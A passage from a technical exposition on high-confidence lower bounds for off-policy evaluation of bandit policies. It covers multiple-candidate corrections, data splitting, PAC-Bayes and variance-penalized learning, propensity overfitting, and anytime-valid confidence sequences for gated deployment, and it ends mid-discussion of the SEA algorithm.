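Candidate policies usually share one log, so the errors in their estimated values are correlated. If B succeeds too often in the log, the estimates are too high for every policy that favours B, so testing a second such policy adds little to the chance of a false bound. The chance that at least one of the $K$ bounds is false then lies between $\delta$ and $K\delta$.

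The empirical Bernstein bound also has slack. With 1,000 cases in the running example, it exceeds 0.68 only if the log contains about 105 successes on B, when 70 are expected. Fewer than one log in 30,000 has that many. The best of 100 similar candidates would have a false bound in fewer than one log in 300. But this calculation uses B's true success probability, which the analyst doesn't know, and sharper bounds have less slack. In a 2026 simulation described later, naive reuse of the data gave false certifications about 10% of the time at a nominal 5% error rate.

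### Dividing δ among the candidates

The simplest remedy is to divide $\delta$ equally, as with a list of truncation thresholds, and compute each candidate's bound at $\delta/K$. The union bound then keeps the chance of any false bound at or below $\delta$. The analyst can pick any candidate for any reason, and its bound is still valid. Maurer and Pontil state this as Corollary 5, in which $\ln(2K/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$:

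$$V(\pi_k)\ge \bar X_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_k^2\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2K/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\quad\text{for all }k.$$

For $K=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm rises from 3.69 to 8.29, which makes the variance term 50% larger and the range term 125% larger. In the running example with 1,000 cases, the margin grows from 0.274 to 0.468 and the bound falls from 0.406 to 0.212. With 10,000 cases, the margin grows only from 0.070 to 0.110.

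The price rises slowly after that. Showing that the target policy beats 0.52 takes about 2,400 cases when it is the only candidate, 5,300 when it is one of 100, 8,300 when it is one of 10,000 and 11,200 when it is one of a million. (These counts assume an average of exactly 0.68, like the earlier ones.)

$K$ must include every policy that the search could have returned, not just those the analyst looked at closely. With 20 types of visitor and two actions, there are about a million deterministic policies. The analyst must also fix this list of policies before looking at the log.

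The shares of $\delta$ need not be equal. An analyst who expects the target policy to do best could give it half of $\delta$ and divide the other half among the remaining 99 policies. The target policy's margin at 1,000 cases would then be 0.306 instead of 0.468, while the other policies' margins would be slightly larger than under equal shares.

### Learning on one part and testing on the rest

Splitting the log removes the need to correct the bound for the number of candidate policies. The analyst searches one part freely, chooses one policy, and computes its bound from the other part. Given the first part, the chosen policy is fixed, so the ordinary bound applies to the second part.

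Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a learning algorithm around this idea. The user supplies the logged episodes, a required value and $\delta$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It puts a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. For each policy it considers, it predicts from the training set what lower bound the test set would give.
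3. If some policies have a predicted bound above the required value, it picks the one with the highest estimated value. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.
4. It computes the chosen policy's lower bound from the test set, once. If the bound reaches the required value, it returns the policy. If not, it returns "No Solution Found".

The probability of returning a policy below the required value is at most $\delta$. The estimates in step 3 are biased because they are self-normalized, but the guarantee still holds because it depends only on step 4.

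In the running example, testing on 800 of 1,000 cases gives a margin of 0.316, smaller than the margin from dividing $\delta$ among three or more candidates. But only 200 cases remain for choosing the policy, so the standard error of the target policy's estimate is 0.16, as large as the difference between the two policies' values. Splitting therefore tends to fail by picking a mediocre candidate that does not pass the test. Dividing $\delta$ lets the analyst use the whole log to choose the policy.

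With few training episodes, the search often found policies that looked excellent and then failed the test. Thomas and colleagues made this less common by searching only mixtures $\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_0$ of a new policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_0$, with $\alpha$ chosen by cross-validation inside the training set. If $\alpha=0.5$ and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture takes it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Mixing also keeps the importance weights small when the initial policy produced the log.

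They tested the method on a small gridworld, Mountain Car and a simulator fitted to a Fortune 20 company's marketing data. The required value was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and $\delta$ was 0.05. On Mountain Car with the truncated empirical Bernstein bound, the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 episodes, but it improved the policy with 900, or with 400 when it used cross-validated mixtures. With 5,000 episodes it found an optimal policy. Approximate bounds, which do not guarantee their confidence level, needed fewer episodes.

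### Repeated attempts

Adjusting the policy and retesting it after each failure raises the chance of accepting a bad policy. Each attempt has a chance of up to $\delta$ of accepting one, so over $k$ attempts the chance can reach $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and twenty attempts, $k\delta$ is 1, so there is no guarantee left.

Dividing $\delta$ by the planned number of attempts restores the guarantee, provided that the analyst learns only that each earlier candidate failed and stops at the first success. The training data then determine the sequence of candidates, as if the analyst had written it down in advance. An analyst who sees the bounds themselves, or looks at which test cases caused the failure, can tailor the next policy to the test set, and dividing $\delta$ by the number of attempts does not correct for this.

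Thomas and colleagues also run their algorithm in rounds and call this version Daedalus. In each round, Daedalus collects new episodes with the policy that looks best among those accepted so far, adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, and tries again to find a policy it can accept. Whenever it accepts a new policy, it discards the test set, because it used those data to help choose the policy that collects the next episodes. Those episodes shape the next candidate, so testing that candidate on the old data would be partly circular.

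Because discarding data is wasteful, the paper recommends a variant that keeps it. The variant's guarantee holds only until the policy first changes, but the paper predicts that the resulting bias will be small compared with the slack in the truncated bound. In the paper's experiments, the variant never accepted a bad policy in the gridworld or the marketing simulator, and it accepted one in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car. These results fit the earlier calculation of how rarely the bound fails, but results on three test problems are not a substitute for a guarantee.

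The rounds did help with learning, since better policies collect data that overlap more with still better policies. With 200 Mountain Car episodes and approximate bounds, a single attempt reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.7 to 0.86 for the variant with rounds.

### Bounds for a whole class of policies

A learning algorithm that adjusts continuous parameters searches infinitely many policies, so $\delta/K$ would be zero. But many of those policies are nearly the same. In the running example, any policy's value is a weighted average of the success probabilities of A and B. Computing a lower bound on each probability at $\delta/2$ therefore gives bounds that hold simultaneously for every mixture of A and B. With 1,000 cases, the target policy's bound is then 0.367, compared with 0.406 if it had been the only candidate and 0.212 if it had been one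 of 100 candidates.

Maurer and Pontil's Theorem 6 extends this idea to classes with contexts. It measures the size of a class by a covering number $\mathcal N$. For any $2n$ cases, $\mathcal N$ representatives are enough to match every policy in the class to within $1/n$ on all the cases at once, after weighted returns have been rescaled to $[0,1]$. With $\mathcal M=10\,\mathcal N$ and at least 16 cases, the lower-bound form says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in the class satisfies

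$$V(\pi)\ge \bar X_\pi-\sqrt{\frac{18\hat\sigma_\pi^2\ln(\mathcal M/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{15b\ln(\mathcal M/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

The proof doubles the sample size because it compares the log with an imaginary second log of the same size. If some policy's bound were false, its results would probably differ noticeably between the two logs. Only each policy's behaviour on those $2n$ cases matters, so a finite number of representative policies is enough. The comparison must allow for errors in both logs, which raises the constants from 2 and 7/3 to 18 and 15.

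These constants make the bound hard to use as a certificate. Even if the class were so simple that $\mathcal N=1$, the margin in the running example would be 1.42 at 1,000 cases, and beating 0.52 would take about 27,600 cases. With real policy classes, $\mathcal N$ is much larger. The theorem is more useful for showing how the amount of data needed grows with the complexity of the class.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count of policies with a distance. Before seeing the log, the analyst chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies, called the prior. The bound then holds at once for every distribution $Q$ that the analyst might choose afterwards, where $V(Q)$ is the value of drawing a fresh policy from $Q$ for each case. In a standard form based on the range,

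$$V(Q)\ge \bar X_Q-b\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is zero when $Q$ equals the prior $P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates on policies that are unlikely under $P$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one policy $\pi$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(\pi))$, which is $\ln K$ for a uniform prior over $K$ policies. Dividing $\delta$ equally among the policies gives the same penalty, and an uneven prior corresponds to dividing $\delta$ unevenly.

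In the running example, the policies "always A" and "always B" are enough to form the mixtures. Drawing B with probability 0.9 gives the target policy, and a prior that draws it with probability 0.1 gives the logging policy. The divergence between these two distributions is only 1.76. With 10,000 cases the margin is 0.224, about twice Hoeffding's margin for one fixed policy, but the bound holds for every mixture at once. Other PAC-Bayes bounds use the sample variance.

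### Penalizing variance during learning

A bound that covers a whole class suggests a way to learn: choose the policy whose lower bound is highest. Maurer and Pontil call a version of this sample variance penalization. In terms of rewards, it maximizes

$$\bar X_\pi-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_\pi^2}{n}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In their example of why this can help, one option always loses 0.5, while the other loses 0 or 1 and averages slightly more than 0.5. Choosing the option with the lower average loss in the data often picks the worse one by chance. A suitable variance penalty avoids this because the better option has no variance, and the expected shortfall then shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. In a simulation with 500 options and up to 500 observations, the penalty gave a consistent advantage, but it was small compared with the remaining loss.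 The penalty can do harm when the best options have the highest variance.

Importance weighting creates much larger differences in variance between policies. The table shows which policy has the highest lower bound in the running example, using the true means and variances. Each bound is the empirical Bernstein bound for one fixed policy.

| Probability of B | Value | Lower bound, 1,000 cases | Lower bound, 10,000 cases |
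|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (logging policy) | 0.52 | 0.468 | 0.506 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.472 | 0.522 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.451 | 0.562 |
| 0.9 (target policy) | 0.68 | 0.406 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.395 | 0.622 |

With 1,000 cases, the policy with the highest bound picks B only slightly more often than the logging policy does. With 10,000, the log contains enough cases of B to justify always picking it.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, applied the penalty to logged bandit data. They adapted Theorem 6 to truncated importance weights and proposed maximizing the penalized estimate over a class of policies, which they state equivalently as minimizing a loss. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) notes that the error in Swaminathan and Joachims's bound shrinks as $1/n$ when the sample variance is small enough.

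Their algorithm, POEM, learns policies that choose an output $y$ for input $x$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y))$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features and $\theta$ is a vector of parameters. The square root in the penalty depends on all the cases at once, so ordinary stochastic gradient methods cannot process a few cases at a time. POEM therefore replaces the standard deviation with an upper bound that is a sum over cases and equals the standard deviation at the current parameters. It improves the policy using this bound, recomputes the bound at the new parameters and repeats.

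Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the data, let it propose labels and recorded only how many were wrong. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item. "Batch" and "stochastic" are two ways of optimizing the same objective, and "no penalty" means $\lambda=0$.

| Dataset | Logging policy | No penalty, batch | POEM, batch | No penalty, stochastic | POEM, stochastic | Trained on the true labels |
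|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 1.519 | 1.143 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 4.614 | 4.517 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 3.023 | 2.522 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 1.118 | 0.996 | 0.222 |

POEM was significantly better in every comparison over ten runs, but the gain ranged from 0.3% to 25%. On Scene, the gain was 25% with stochastic optimization and 2% with batch optimization, so most of that 25% probably came from difficulty optimizing the unpenalized objective. The best evidence for the penalty itself comes from TMC, where the penalty reduced errors by 17% or more with both optimizers.

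The penalized estimate is not a lower bound on the learned policy's value. The theorem would require $\lambda=\sqrt{18\ln(\mathcal M/\delta)}$, which is at least 9.8 at 95% confidence, and a range term that the objective omits. POEM picks $\lambda$ from a grid spanning six orders of magnitude, using a quarter of the log for validation, and sets the truncation threshold from the training propensities. In the running example with 1,000 cases, a penalty of $\lambda=1$ gives a figure of about 0.61. Even for a single policy fixed in advance, a figure calculated this way would exceed the true value in about one log in seven. To certify a POEM policy, a company has to test it on cases not used in training or tuning.

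### Propensity overfitting

A flexible policy can also get a higher estimate by matching the actions the logging policy happened to take. Suppose each of 1,000 visitors has unique features that reveal nothing about which action will succeed. The success probabilities are still 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, so no policy has a value above 0.7. A policy could memorize the log by picking the logged action for each logged visitor and A for anyone else. Its value on new visitors would be 0.5.

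Every logged action matches this policy's choice, so each A gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each B a weight of 10. The expected estimate is 0.45/0.9 + 0.07 × 10 = 1.2, which no policy can achieve because rewards never exceed 1. The variance is about 6.1, not much more than the target policy's 5.2, so a variance penalty offers little protection. The ordinary empirical Bernstein bound is about 0.90.

This is propensity overfitting. One warning sign is that the average weight is 2 instead of about 1. But a policy that repeats the logged action for visitors who succeeded and switches for the others has the same estimate with an average weight of 1.2, which is much harder to notice in a log of this size.

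Negative rewards create the opposite problem. If a failure earns −1 and a success 0, a policy that avoids every logged action has a weight of 0 on every sample. Its estimate is 0, the best possible, and its sample variance is also 0. Swaminathan and Joachims describe this problem and prevent it with the same shift of the rewards that truncation requires, which gives a policy that avoids every logged action the worst possible estimate. The shift doesn't prevent memorization, which occurred in the first example even though the rewards were already 0 and 1.

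A held-out test set guards against memorization because it contains different visitors, for whom the memorizing policy picks A. A bound that holds for the whole class guards against it by being looser when the class is more flexible. If its policies can choose separately for each of 2,000 visitors, the class has $2^{2000}$ patterns of behaviour, and the range term in Theorem 6 is over 200.

### Good data on the best policy are enough

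Many guarantees for learned policies require the logging policy to take every action reasonably often in every context. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) showed that this requirement is unnecessary if the learner maximizes a lower bound instead of an estimate of the policy's value.

Let $\hat V(\pi)$ be the estimate for policy $\pi$ and $R(\pi)$ its margin. Suppose that all the margins are valid at once, so that $|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)|\le R(\pi)$ for every policy in the class. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest lower bound $\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)$, and $\pi^*$ the one with the highest true value. Then

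$$V(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\pi^*)-R(\pi^*)\ge V(\pi^*)-2R(\pi^*).$$

The first inequality holds because the chosen policy's bound is valid, the second because that bound is the highest, and the third because the estimate for the best policy is too low by at most $R(\pi^*)$. The other policies' margins do not appear in the final bound. A poorly covered policy might have a very inaccurate estimate, but its margin is correspondingly large, so it cannot be chosen unless it really is good.

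Suppose the running example also has an action C that succeeds with probability 0.3 and that the logging policy picks with probability 0.001. In the estimate for "always C", each success on C has a weight of 1,000. About a quarter of logs with 1,000 cases contain at least one such success, and in those logs the estimate for "always C" is at least 1.0, while the estimate for "always B" is about 0.7. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimate then deploys the worst action. If the log contains exactly one C and it succeeds, the standard errors are about 1.0 for "always C" and 0.08 for "always B", so subtracting a third of a standard error from each estimate is enough to reverse the choice.

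The argument needs margins that hold for the whole class at once without a limit on the weights. Jin and colleagues prove an inequality of this kind for deterministic policies and doubly robust estimates. Write $\mu_i$ for the logging policy's probability of the action that $\pi$ would choose in case $i$, whether or not that action was logged. The margin is $\beta S(\pi)$, where $S(\pi)$ is the largest of

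$$\frac1n\left(\sum_{i:\,a_i=\pi(x_i)}\frac{1}{\mu_i^2}\right)^{1/2},\qquad \frac1n\left(\sum_i\frac1{\mu_i}\right)^{1/2},\qquad \frac1n\left(\sum_i\frac1{\mu_i^3}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The first quantity measures how much the estimate could vary given the logged actions, and the second is its counterpart when only the contexts are known. The third allows for error in the first, much as part of the range term in the ordinary inequality allows for error in the sample variance. None of the three uses the rewards. For a fixed logging policy, the inequality states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

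$$|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)|\le\beta S(\pi)\quad\text{for all }\pi,$$

$$\beta=10\sqrt{2\big(d\ln(nm^2)+\ln(16/\delta)\big)},$$

where $m$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the Natarajan dimension of the class. This dimension is the largest number of contexts at which the class can switch between two actions independently.

Jin and colleagues call this a generalization of the empirical Bernstein inequality because it covers unbounded weights and, with a larger $\beta$, logging policies that adapt to earlier rewards. Large weights still increase $S$. In the earlier trial, which treated high-risk patients with probability 1/1000, a single such patient among 1,000 raises $S$ to about 0.18 for a policy that treats everyone. The sample variance would reflect that patient only if the trial had treated them.

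The inequality is far too loose to serve as a certificate. For example, the class containing only "always A" and "always B" has $d=1$. With 1,000 cases, $S$ is about 0.1 for "always B" and $\beta$ is 53, so the margin is 5.3. Showing that "always B" has a value above 0.52 would take about 1.3 million cases, compared with 2,300 for the ordinary bound on a policy fixed in advance.

Its main use is to show how learning depends on overlap. If the logging policy takes the best policy's action with probability at least $C$ in every context, the learned policy's shortfall is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/(Cn)}$, ignoring logarithms. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. If the best policy has poor coverage, the learned policy is still nearly as good as any well-covered policy in the class. Swaminathan and Joachims had similarly observed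 that the important factor is how well the logging policy explores the outputs with good outcomes.

The experiments agree with the theory, with some exceptions. In a simulation with five actions, the logging policy took the best action 90% of the time and the second-best 1%. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value often missed the best one, while penalizing uncertainty usually found it. When the second-best action had the good coverage instead, the penalty led to choosing that action. The two methods performed alike when all five actions had equal coverage. In simulations with contexts, a strong penalty made results worse when coverage alternated between good and bad actions, and both methods did poorly when the log rarely contained the best actions.

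The penalty helped on many of 33 public classification datasets turned into bandit logs, especially when the logging policy had nearly stopped exploring some actions. Here too, $\beta$ was chosen by cross-validation, from values between 0.1 and 15. These values are well below the 53 that the theorem requires even for the simplest class, so a policy learned this way still needs a separate test to certify it.

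## Bounds for data that arrive over time

The empirical Bernstein bound requires the analyst to fix the sample size before testing a policy on fresh cases. But logs keep growing, and an analyst whose policy fails at 1,000 cases will want to wait for more and compute the bound again. The bound's guarantee does not cover this repeated testing. It also does not cover logging policies that change as they learn from earlier outcomes, as many do.

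### Stopping when the result looks good

If a lower bound is false in exactly 5% of logs at any given size, and an analyst checks it at 1,000 cases and again at 2,000, it will be false at one or both sizes in about 8% of logs. More checks raise this figure. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an average that keeps updating will eventually exceed its expectation by any fixed multiple of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. A bound whose margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ is therefore certain to be false at some point if the analyst keeps checking indefinitely.

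The empirical Bernstein bound fails less often than its nominal error rate allows. In a very large log, it is false at a single look only about 0.3% of the time, so a few looks do little harm, but continuous monitoring can still use up this margin.

A crude remedy is to divide $\delta$ among all possible looks. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) gives the look after case $t$ a share of about $0.61\,\delta/t^2$, and the shares add up to $\delta$ over an endless log. In the running example, this raises the margin at 1,000 cases from 0.274 to 0.81. An analyst who looks first at 1,000 cases and then only each time the log doubles can let $t$ count looks instead of cases, which gives a margin of 0.297 at the first look.

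### Logging policies that learn

Suppose the logging policy picks action B less often after B fails. Early failures then make later log entries for B rarer and their weights larger, so the weighted returns are no longer independent. The analyst also may not know the largest weight in advance, because it depends on what the logging algorithm learns.

One useful property survives. If the weight $w_t$ of case $t$ uses the logging policy's probabilities at that moment, they cancel as they do for a fixed logging policy:

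$$\mathbb{E}[w_tR_t\mid\text{past}]=V(\pi).$$

Past outcomes can change the spread of the next weighted return but not its expectation.

### Confidence sequences

A lower confidence sequence is a series of bounds $L_1,L_2,\dots$ with

$$\Pr\big(L_t\le V(\pi)\text{ for every }t\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

A fixed-sample bound satisfies $\Pr(L_t\le V(\pi))\ge1-\delta$ for each $t$ separately. The bound can fail at different times on different logs, so the fraction of logs on which it ever fails can exceed $\delta$. A confidence sequence keeps that fraction at or below $\delta$. The analyst can therefore stop at any time, for any reason based on the data so far, and report the current bound. If the policy's value is constant, the analyst can also report the highest bound so far.

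*AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses confidence sequences to decide when a game-playing agent has played enough hands for an accurate estimate of its average payoff.

### Betting against a value

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, explain the construction as a bet. A skeptic doubts that the target policy's value is $v$ and starts with a wealth of 1. In the simplest version, the skeptic's wealth after $t$ cases is

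$$K_t(v)=\prod_{i=1}^t\big(1+\lambda_i(X_i-v)\big),$$

where $X_i$ is the weighted return. The skeptic chooses the stake $\lambda_i$ between 0 and $1/v$ from earlier cases only. With non-negative returns, no factor can be negative. If $v$ is the true value, each factor has expectation 1 given the past, so the wealth cannot grow on average.

In the running example, suppose the skeptic bets against a value of 0.52 with a constant stake of 0.04.

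| Logged case | Wealth multiplied by | Share if the value is 0.52 | Share if the value is 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on B | 1.339 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| Success on A | 0.984 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Failure on either | 0.979 | 0.498 | 0.480 |

The average multiplier is exactly 1 if the value is 0.52 and 1.0064 if it is 0.68.

Ville's inequality states that a non-negative process that starts at 1 and cannot grow on average has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. To see why, suppose the process is the wealth of a skeptic who stops betting once it reaches $1/\delta$. The expected wealth is still at most 1. If the wealth reached $1/\delta$ with probability greater than $\delta$, those cases alone would bring the expected wealth above 1, which is impossible.

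The analyst makes this bet against every candidate value at once and discards a value when the wealth from betting against it reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 at 95% confidence. The lower bound is the smallest remaining value. It can exceed the true value only if the analyst has discarded the true value, and the probability that this ever happens is at most $\delta$.

If the true value is 0.68, a skeptic who bets against 0.52 with a stake of 0.04 typically reaches a wealth of 20 after about 1,020 cases. That stake is close to the best possible, but the skeptic could not know this beforehand. With a stake of 0.1, the wealth would tend towards zero even though 0.52 is the wrong value. Poor stakes lower the bound but can't make it invalid.

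### Squared errors of past predictions

The empirical Bernstein version replaces each factor with a smaller exponential that is easier to work with. Waudby-Smith and colleagues start from an inequality due to Fan and colleagues. For $u\ge-1$ and $0\le\lambda<1$,

$$e^{\lambda u-\psi(\lambda)u^2}\le1+\lambda u,\qquad \psi(\lambda)=-\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda.$$

Let $m_{t-1}$ be a prediction of the next weighted return, namely the average so far or 1, whichever is smaller. Before the first case, any guess between 0 and 1 will do. Set $u=X_t-m_{t-1}$, which is at least −1 because $X_t\ge0$ and $m_{t-1}\le1$. Writing $V$ for $V(\pi)$, and taking expectations given the past,

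$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(X_t-V)-\psi(\lambda)(X_t-m_{t-1})^2}\big]\le e^{\lambda(m_{t-1}-V)}\big(1+\lambda(V-m_{t-1})\big)\le1.$$

The first step takes $e^{\lambda(m_{t-1}-V)}$ outside the expectation and applies Fan's inequality to the rest. The second uses $1+x\le e^x$. The product of these exponentials is therefore another non-negative process that cannot grow on average. Applying Ville's inequality, taking logarithms and rearranging gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $t$ at once,

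$$V(\pi)\ge\bar X_t-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\psi(\lambda)\,Q_t}{\lambda t},\qquad Q_t=\sum_{i=1}^t(X_i-m_{i-1})^2.$$

The sum of squared prediction errors $Q_t$ replaces the sample variance. If the returns have a constant variance, $Q_t/t$ approaches that variance. In the running example, errors in the early predictions add less than 1% to $Q_t$ after 1,000 cases.

For small $\lambda$, $\psi(\lambda)$ is about $\lambda^2/2$. The margin is then smallest, at about $\sqrt{2Q_t\ln(1/\delta)}/t$, when $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/Q_t}$. This minimum is the variance term of Bennett's inequality with $Q_t/t$ in place of $\sigma^2$. But the best $\lambda$ depends on the sample size, and the analyst must choose $\lambda$ before seeing the data. In the example, $\lambda=0.034$ is best near 1,000 cases. With that $\lambda$, the margin is 0.179 near 1,000 cases and never falls below 0.09, however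 long the log grows.

One solution is to choose a new $\lambda_i$ for each case from the earlier ones, which gives

$$V(\pi)\ge\frac{\sum_i\lambda_iX_i-\ln(1/\delta)-\sum_i\psi(\lambda_i)(X_i-m_{i-1})^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

The $\lambda_i$ weight the observations. Waudby-Smith and colleagues make these weights shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{t\ln t}$, scaled by a running estimate of the variance. Because the observations then count unequally, this bound requires the policy's value to be constant.

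Averaging the exponential processes over many values of $\lambda$ avoids that requirement. If none of the processes can grow in expectation, their average can't either. Every case has equal weight, so the result bounds the average value over the cases logged so far, even if the value changes from case to case.

### A closed-form bound

Waudby-Smith and colleagues also use a technique called stitching. It divides the log into stretches during which $Q_t$ grows by a factor of about 2.72, and gives the $k$th stretch a share $\delta/(1.65k^2)$ of the allowed error. One value of $\lambda$ works well throughout each stretch. Writing $\bar Q_t$ for the larger of $Q_t$ and 1, the result is

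$$V(\pi)\ge\bar X_t-\frac{\sqrt{2.13\,\ell_t\bar Q_t+1.76\,\ell_t^2}+1.33\,\ell_t}{t},$$

$$\ell_t=2\ln(1+\ln\bar Q_t)+\ln\frac{1.65}{\delta}.$$

If the value changes over time, the left-hand side is again the average value so far. Waudby-Smith and colleagues print $\ell_t^2$ in the last term, but the stitching argument gives $\ell_t$, which also appears in their similar bound for the distribution of rewards. The printed version is also valid, because $\ell_t$ exceeds 1, but it would raise the margin in the running example from 0.309 to 0.384 at 1,000 cases.

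The next table gives margins for the running example at 95% confidence, assuming $Q_t=5.21t$.

| Cases | Fixed-sample empirical Bernstein | Any time, λ = 0.034 | Any time, closed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.274 | 0.179 | 0.309 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

The fixed-sample margin is the widest of the three at 100 cases because it includes the range of 9, but it is the narrowest in large logs. If the average is exactly 0.68, the closed-form bound passes 0.52 at about 3,700 cases, compared with 2,400 for a sample size fixed in advance. The closed-form bound needs about 50% more data, but it lets the analyst check after every case.

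When the weighted returns have finite variance, the closed-form margin shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{\ln\ln t/t}$. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this rate as optimal. Because the double logarithm grows slowly, $\ell_t$ rises from 8.0 at 1,000 cases to 8.8 at 100,000. If an adaptive logging policy makes the weights grow without limit, $Q_t$ can rise faster than $t$. The margin then shrinks more slowly, or not at all, but the bound is still valid.

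In simulations by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the mixture bound was much tighter than the closed form, even though the mixture bound's theoretical rate of $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$ is slightly slower. Bounds from the original bets were tighter than those with a changing $\lambda_i$, but they failed when the policy's value changed abruptly after 1,000 cases, while the mixture bound continued to hold.

### Unknown maximum weights

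The proof requires $X_t\ge0$ but no upper limit on the weighted return, because a lower bound can fail when returns are far below their expectation, and returns cannot fall below zero. A large return adds to $Q_t$ only if it occurs.

In the earlier trial example, treated patients had a weight of 5, except for the one in a thousand who were high-risk, whose weight was 1,000 if treated. With 1,000 patients, all of whom recover if treated, the possible weight of 1,000 made the fixed-sample margin about 8.8. In 999 logs out of 1,000, no high-risk patient is treated, and the closed-form margin is about 0.27.

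If a patient does receive it and recovers, $Q_t$ jumps from about 4,000 to about a million and the margin rises to 4.4. The analyst can still report the bound from before that patient, because all the bounds hold simultaneously. The original bet handles this event better, because with a stake of 0.04 the recovery would multiply the wealth against any value between 0 and 1 by about 41, while the exponential in the empirical Bernstein version would be practically zero.

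As with fixed samples, replacing each reward $R_t$ with $1-R_t$ before weighting and subtracting the resulting lower bound from 1 gives an upper bound. This again requires no maximum weight, because $w_t(1-R_t)$ is also non-negative. In the running example, the upper margin at 1,000 cases is about 0.21, smaller than the lower margin of 0.31 because failures on B are rarer than successes. A two-sided interval would use $\delta/2$ for each side.

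Doubly robust estimates also fit this construction if the reward model uses only earlier cases and the analyst limits how far the estimates can fall below zero.

Betting sequences usually have no closed form, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* points out that each update takes more computation as the log grows. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) adds that they require more choices, such as a betting strategy. Karampatziakis and colleagues reduced the computation by replacing the logarithm of the wealth with a quadratic lower bound. Their method processed 500,000 cases in 32 seconds, while optimizing the exact wealth took about four and a half hours.

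Their main method also bets on the weights, whose expectation is 1, and it requires a known maximum weight. In 1,000 simulated logs of 100,000 cases each, its error rate was close to the permitted 5% but did not exceed it. Leaving out the bet on the weights made the bound more conservative.

### The conditions that remain

The analyst must know the probability that the logging policy assigned to each logged action at the time it was chosen. The logging policy must also always give a positive probability to any action that the target policy might take. Thompson sampling, which picks actions at random according to how likely they are to be best, meets this condition, though its probabilities can be hard to compute. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms do not meet it, because past data completely determine their next action.

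Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, after rescaling if necessary. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also assume that logged actions do not influence later contexts or the rewards available in later cases. If they do, as when a patient's next state depends on the last dose, the bound still covers an average of one-step values. But those values depend on the history that the logging policy created, which would have been different under the target policy. They leave extending the method to such sequences as an open problem.

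### Gated deployment

Karampatziakis and colleagues use confidence sequences to decide when to replace a policy in production. A candidate policy stays in a staging area while the current policy continues to act and log data. After each case, the system updates an interval for the candidate's value minus the current policy's value. It switches to the candidate if the whole interval is above zero and discards the candidate if the whole interval is below zero.

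The difference between the two values is the expectation of

$$wR-R=(w-1)R.$$

This removes the need to estimate the current policy's value separately. Their version requires a known maximum weight, but Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that a lower bound on the difference does not need one, because $(w-1)R$ is never below −1. In the running example, the closed-form version of this bound would rise above zero at about 3,450 cases if the average difference equals its true value of 0.16. This is fewer than the 3,700 cases needed to pass a known value of 0.52, because successes on A, which both policies share, partly cancel in the difference.

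Karampatziakis and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for the correct label. The candidate was better by about 0.17. At 99% confidence, the interval rose above zero after 657 cases, averaged over five runs. An A/B test monitored with a confidence sequence needed 440 cases, 220 for each policy. Gated deployment needed about 50% more data, but it did not use the candidate before the decision. The A/B test would have given the candidate 220 cases even if it had been the worse policy.

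### Safe exploration without a correction

Earlier work on safe deployment did not always correct for checking the bounds repeatedly as data arrive. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) proposed an algorithm called SEA for tasks such as ranking search results. SEA starts with a baseline policy and trains a new one on the logged data. After every case, it computes Maurer and Pontil's bounds for both policies and switches to the new policy when its lower bound reaches the deployed policy's upper bound.

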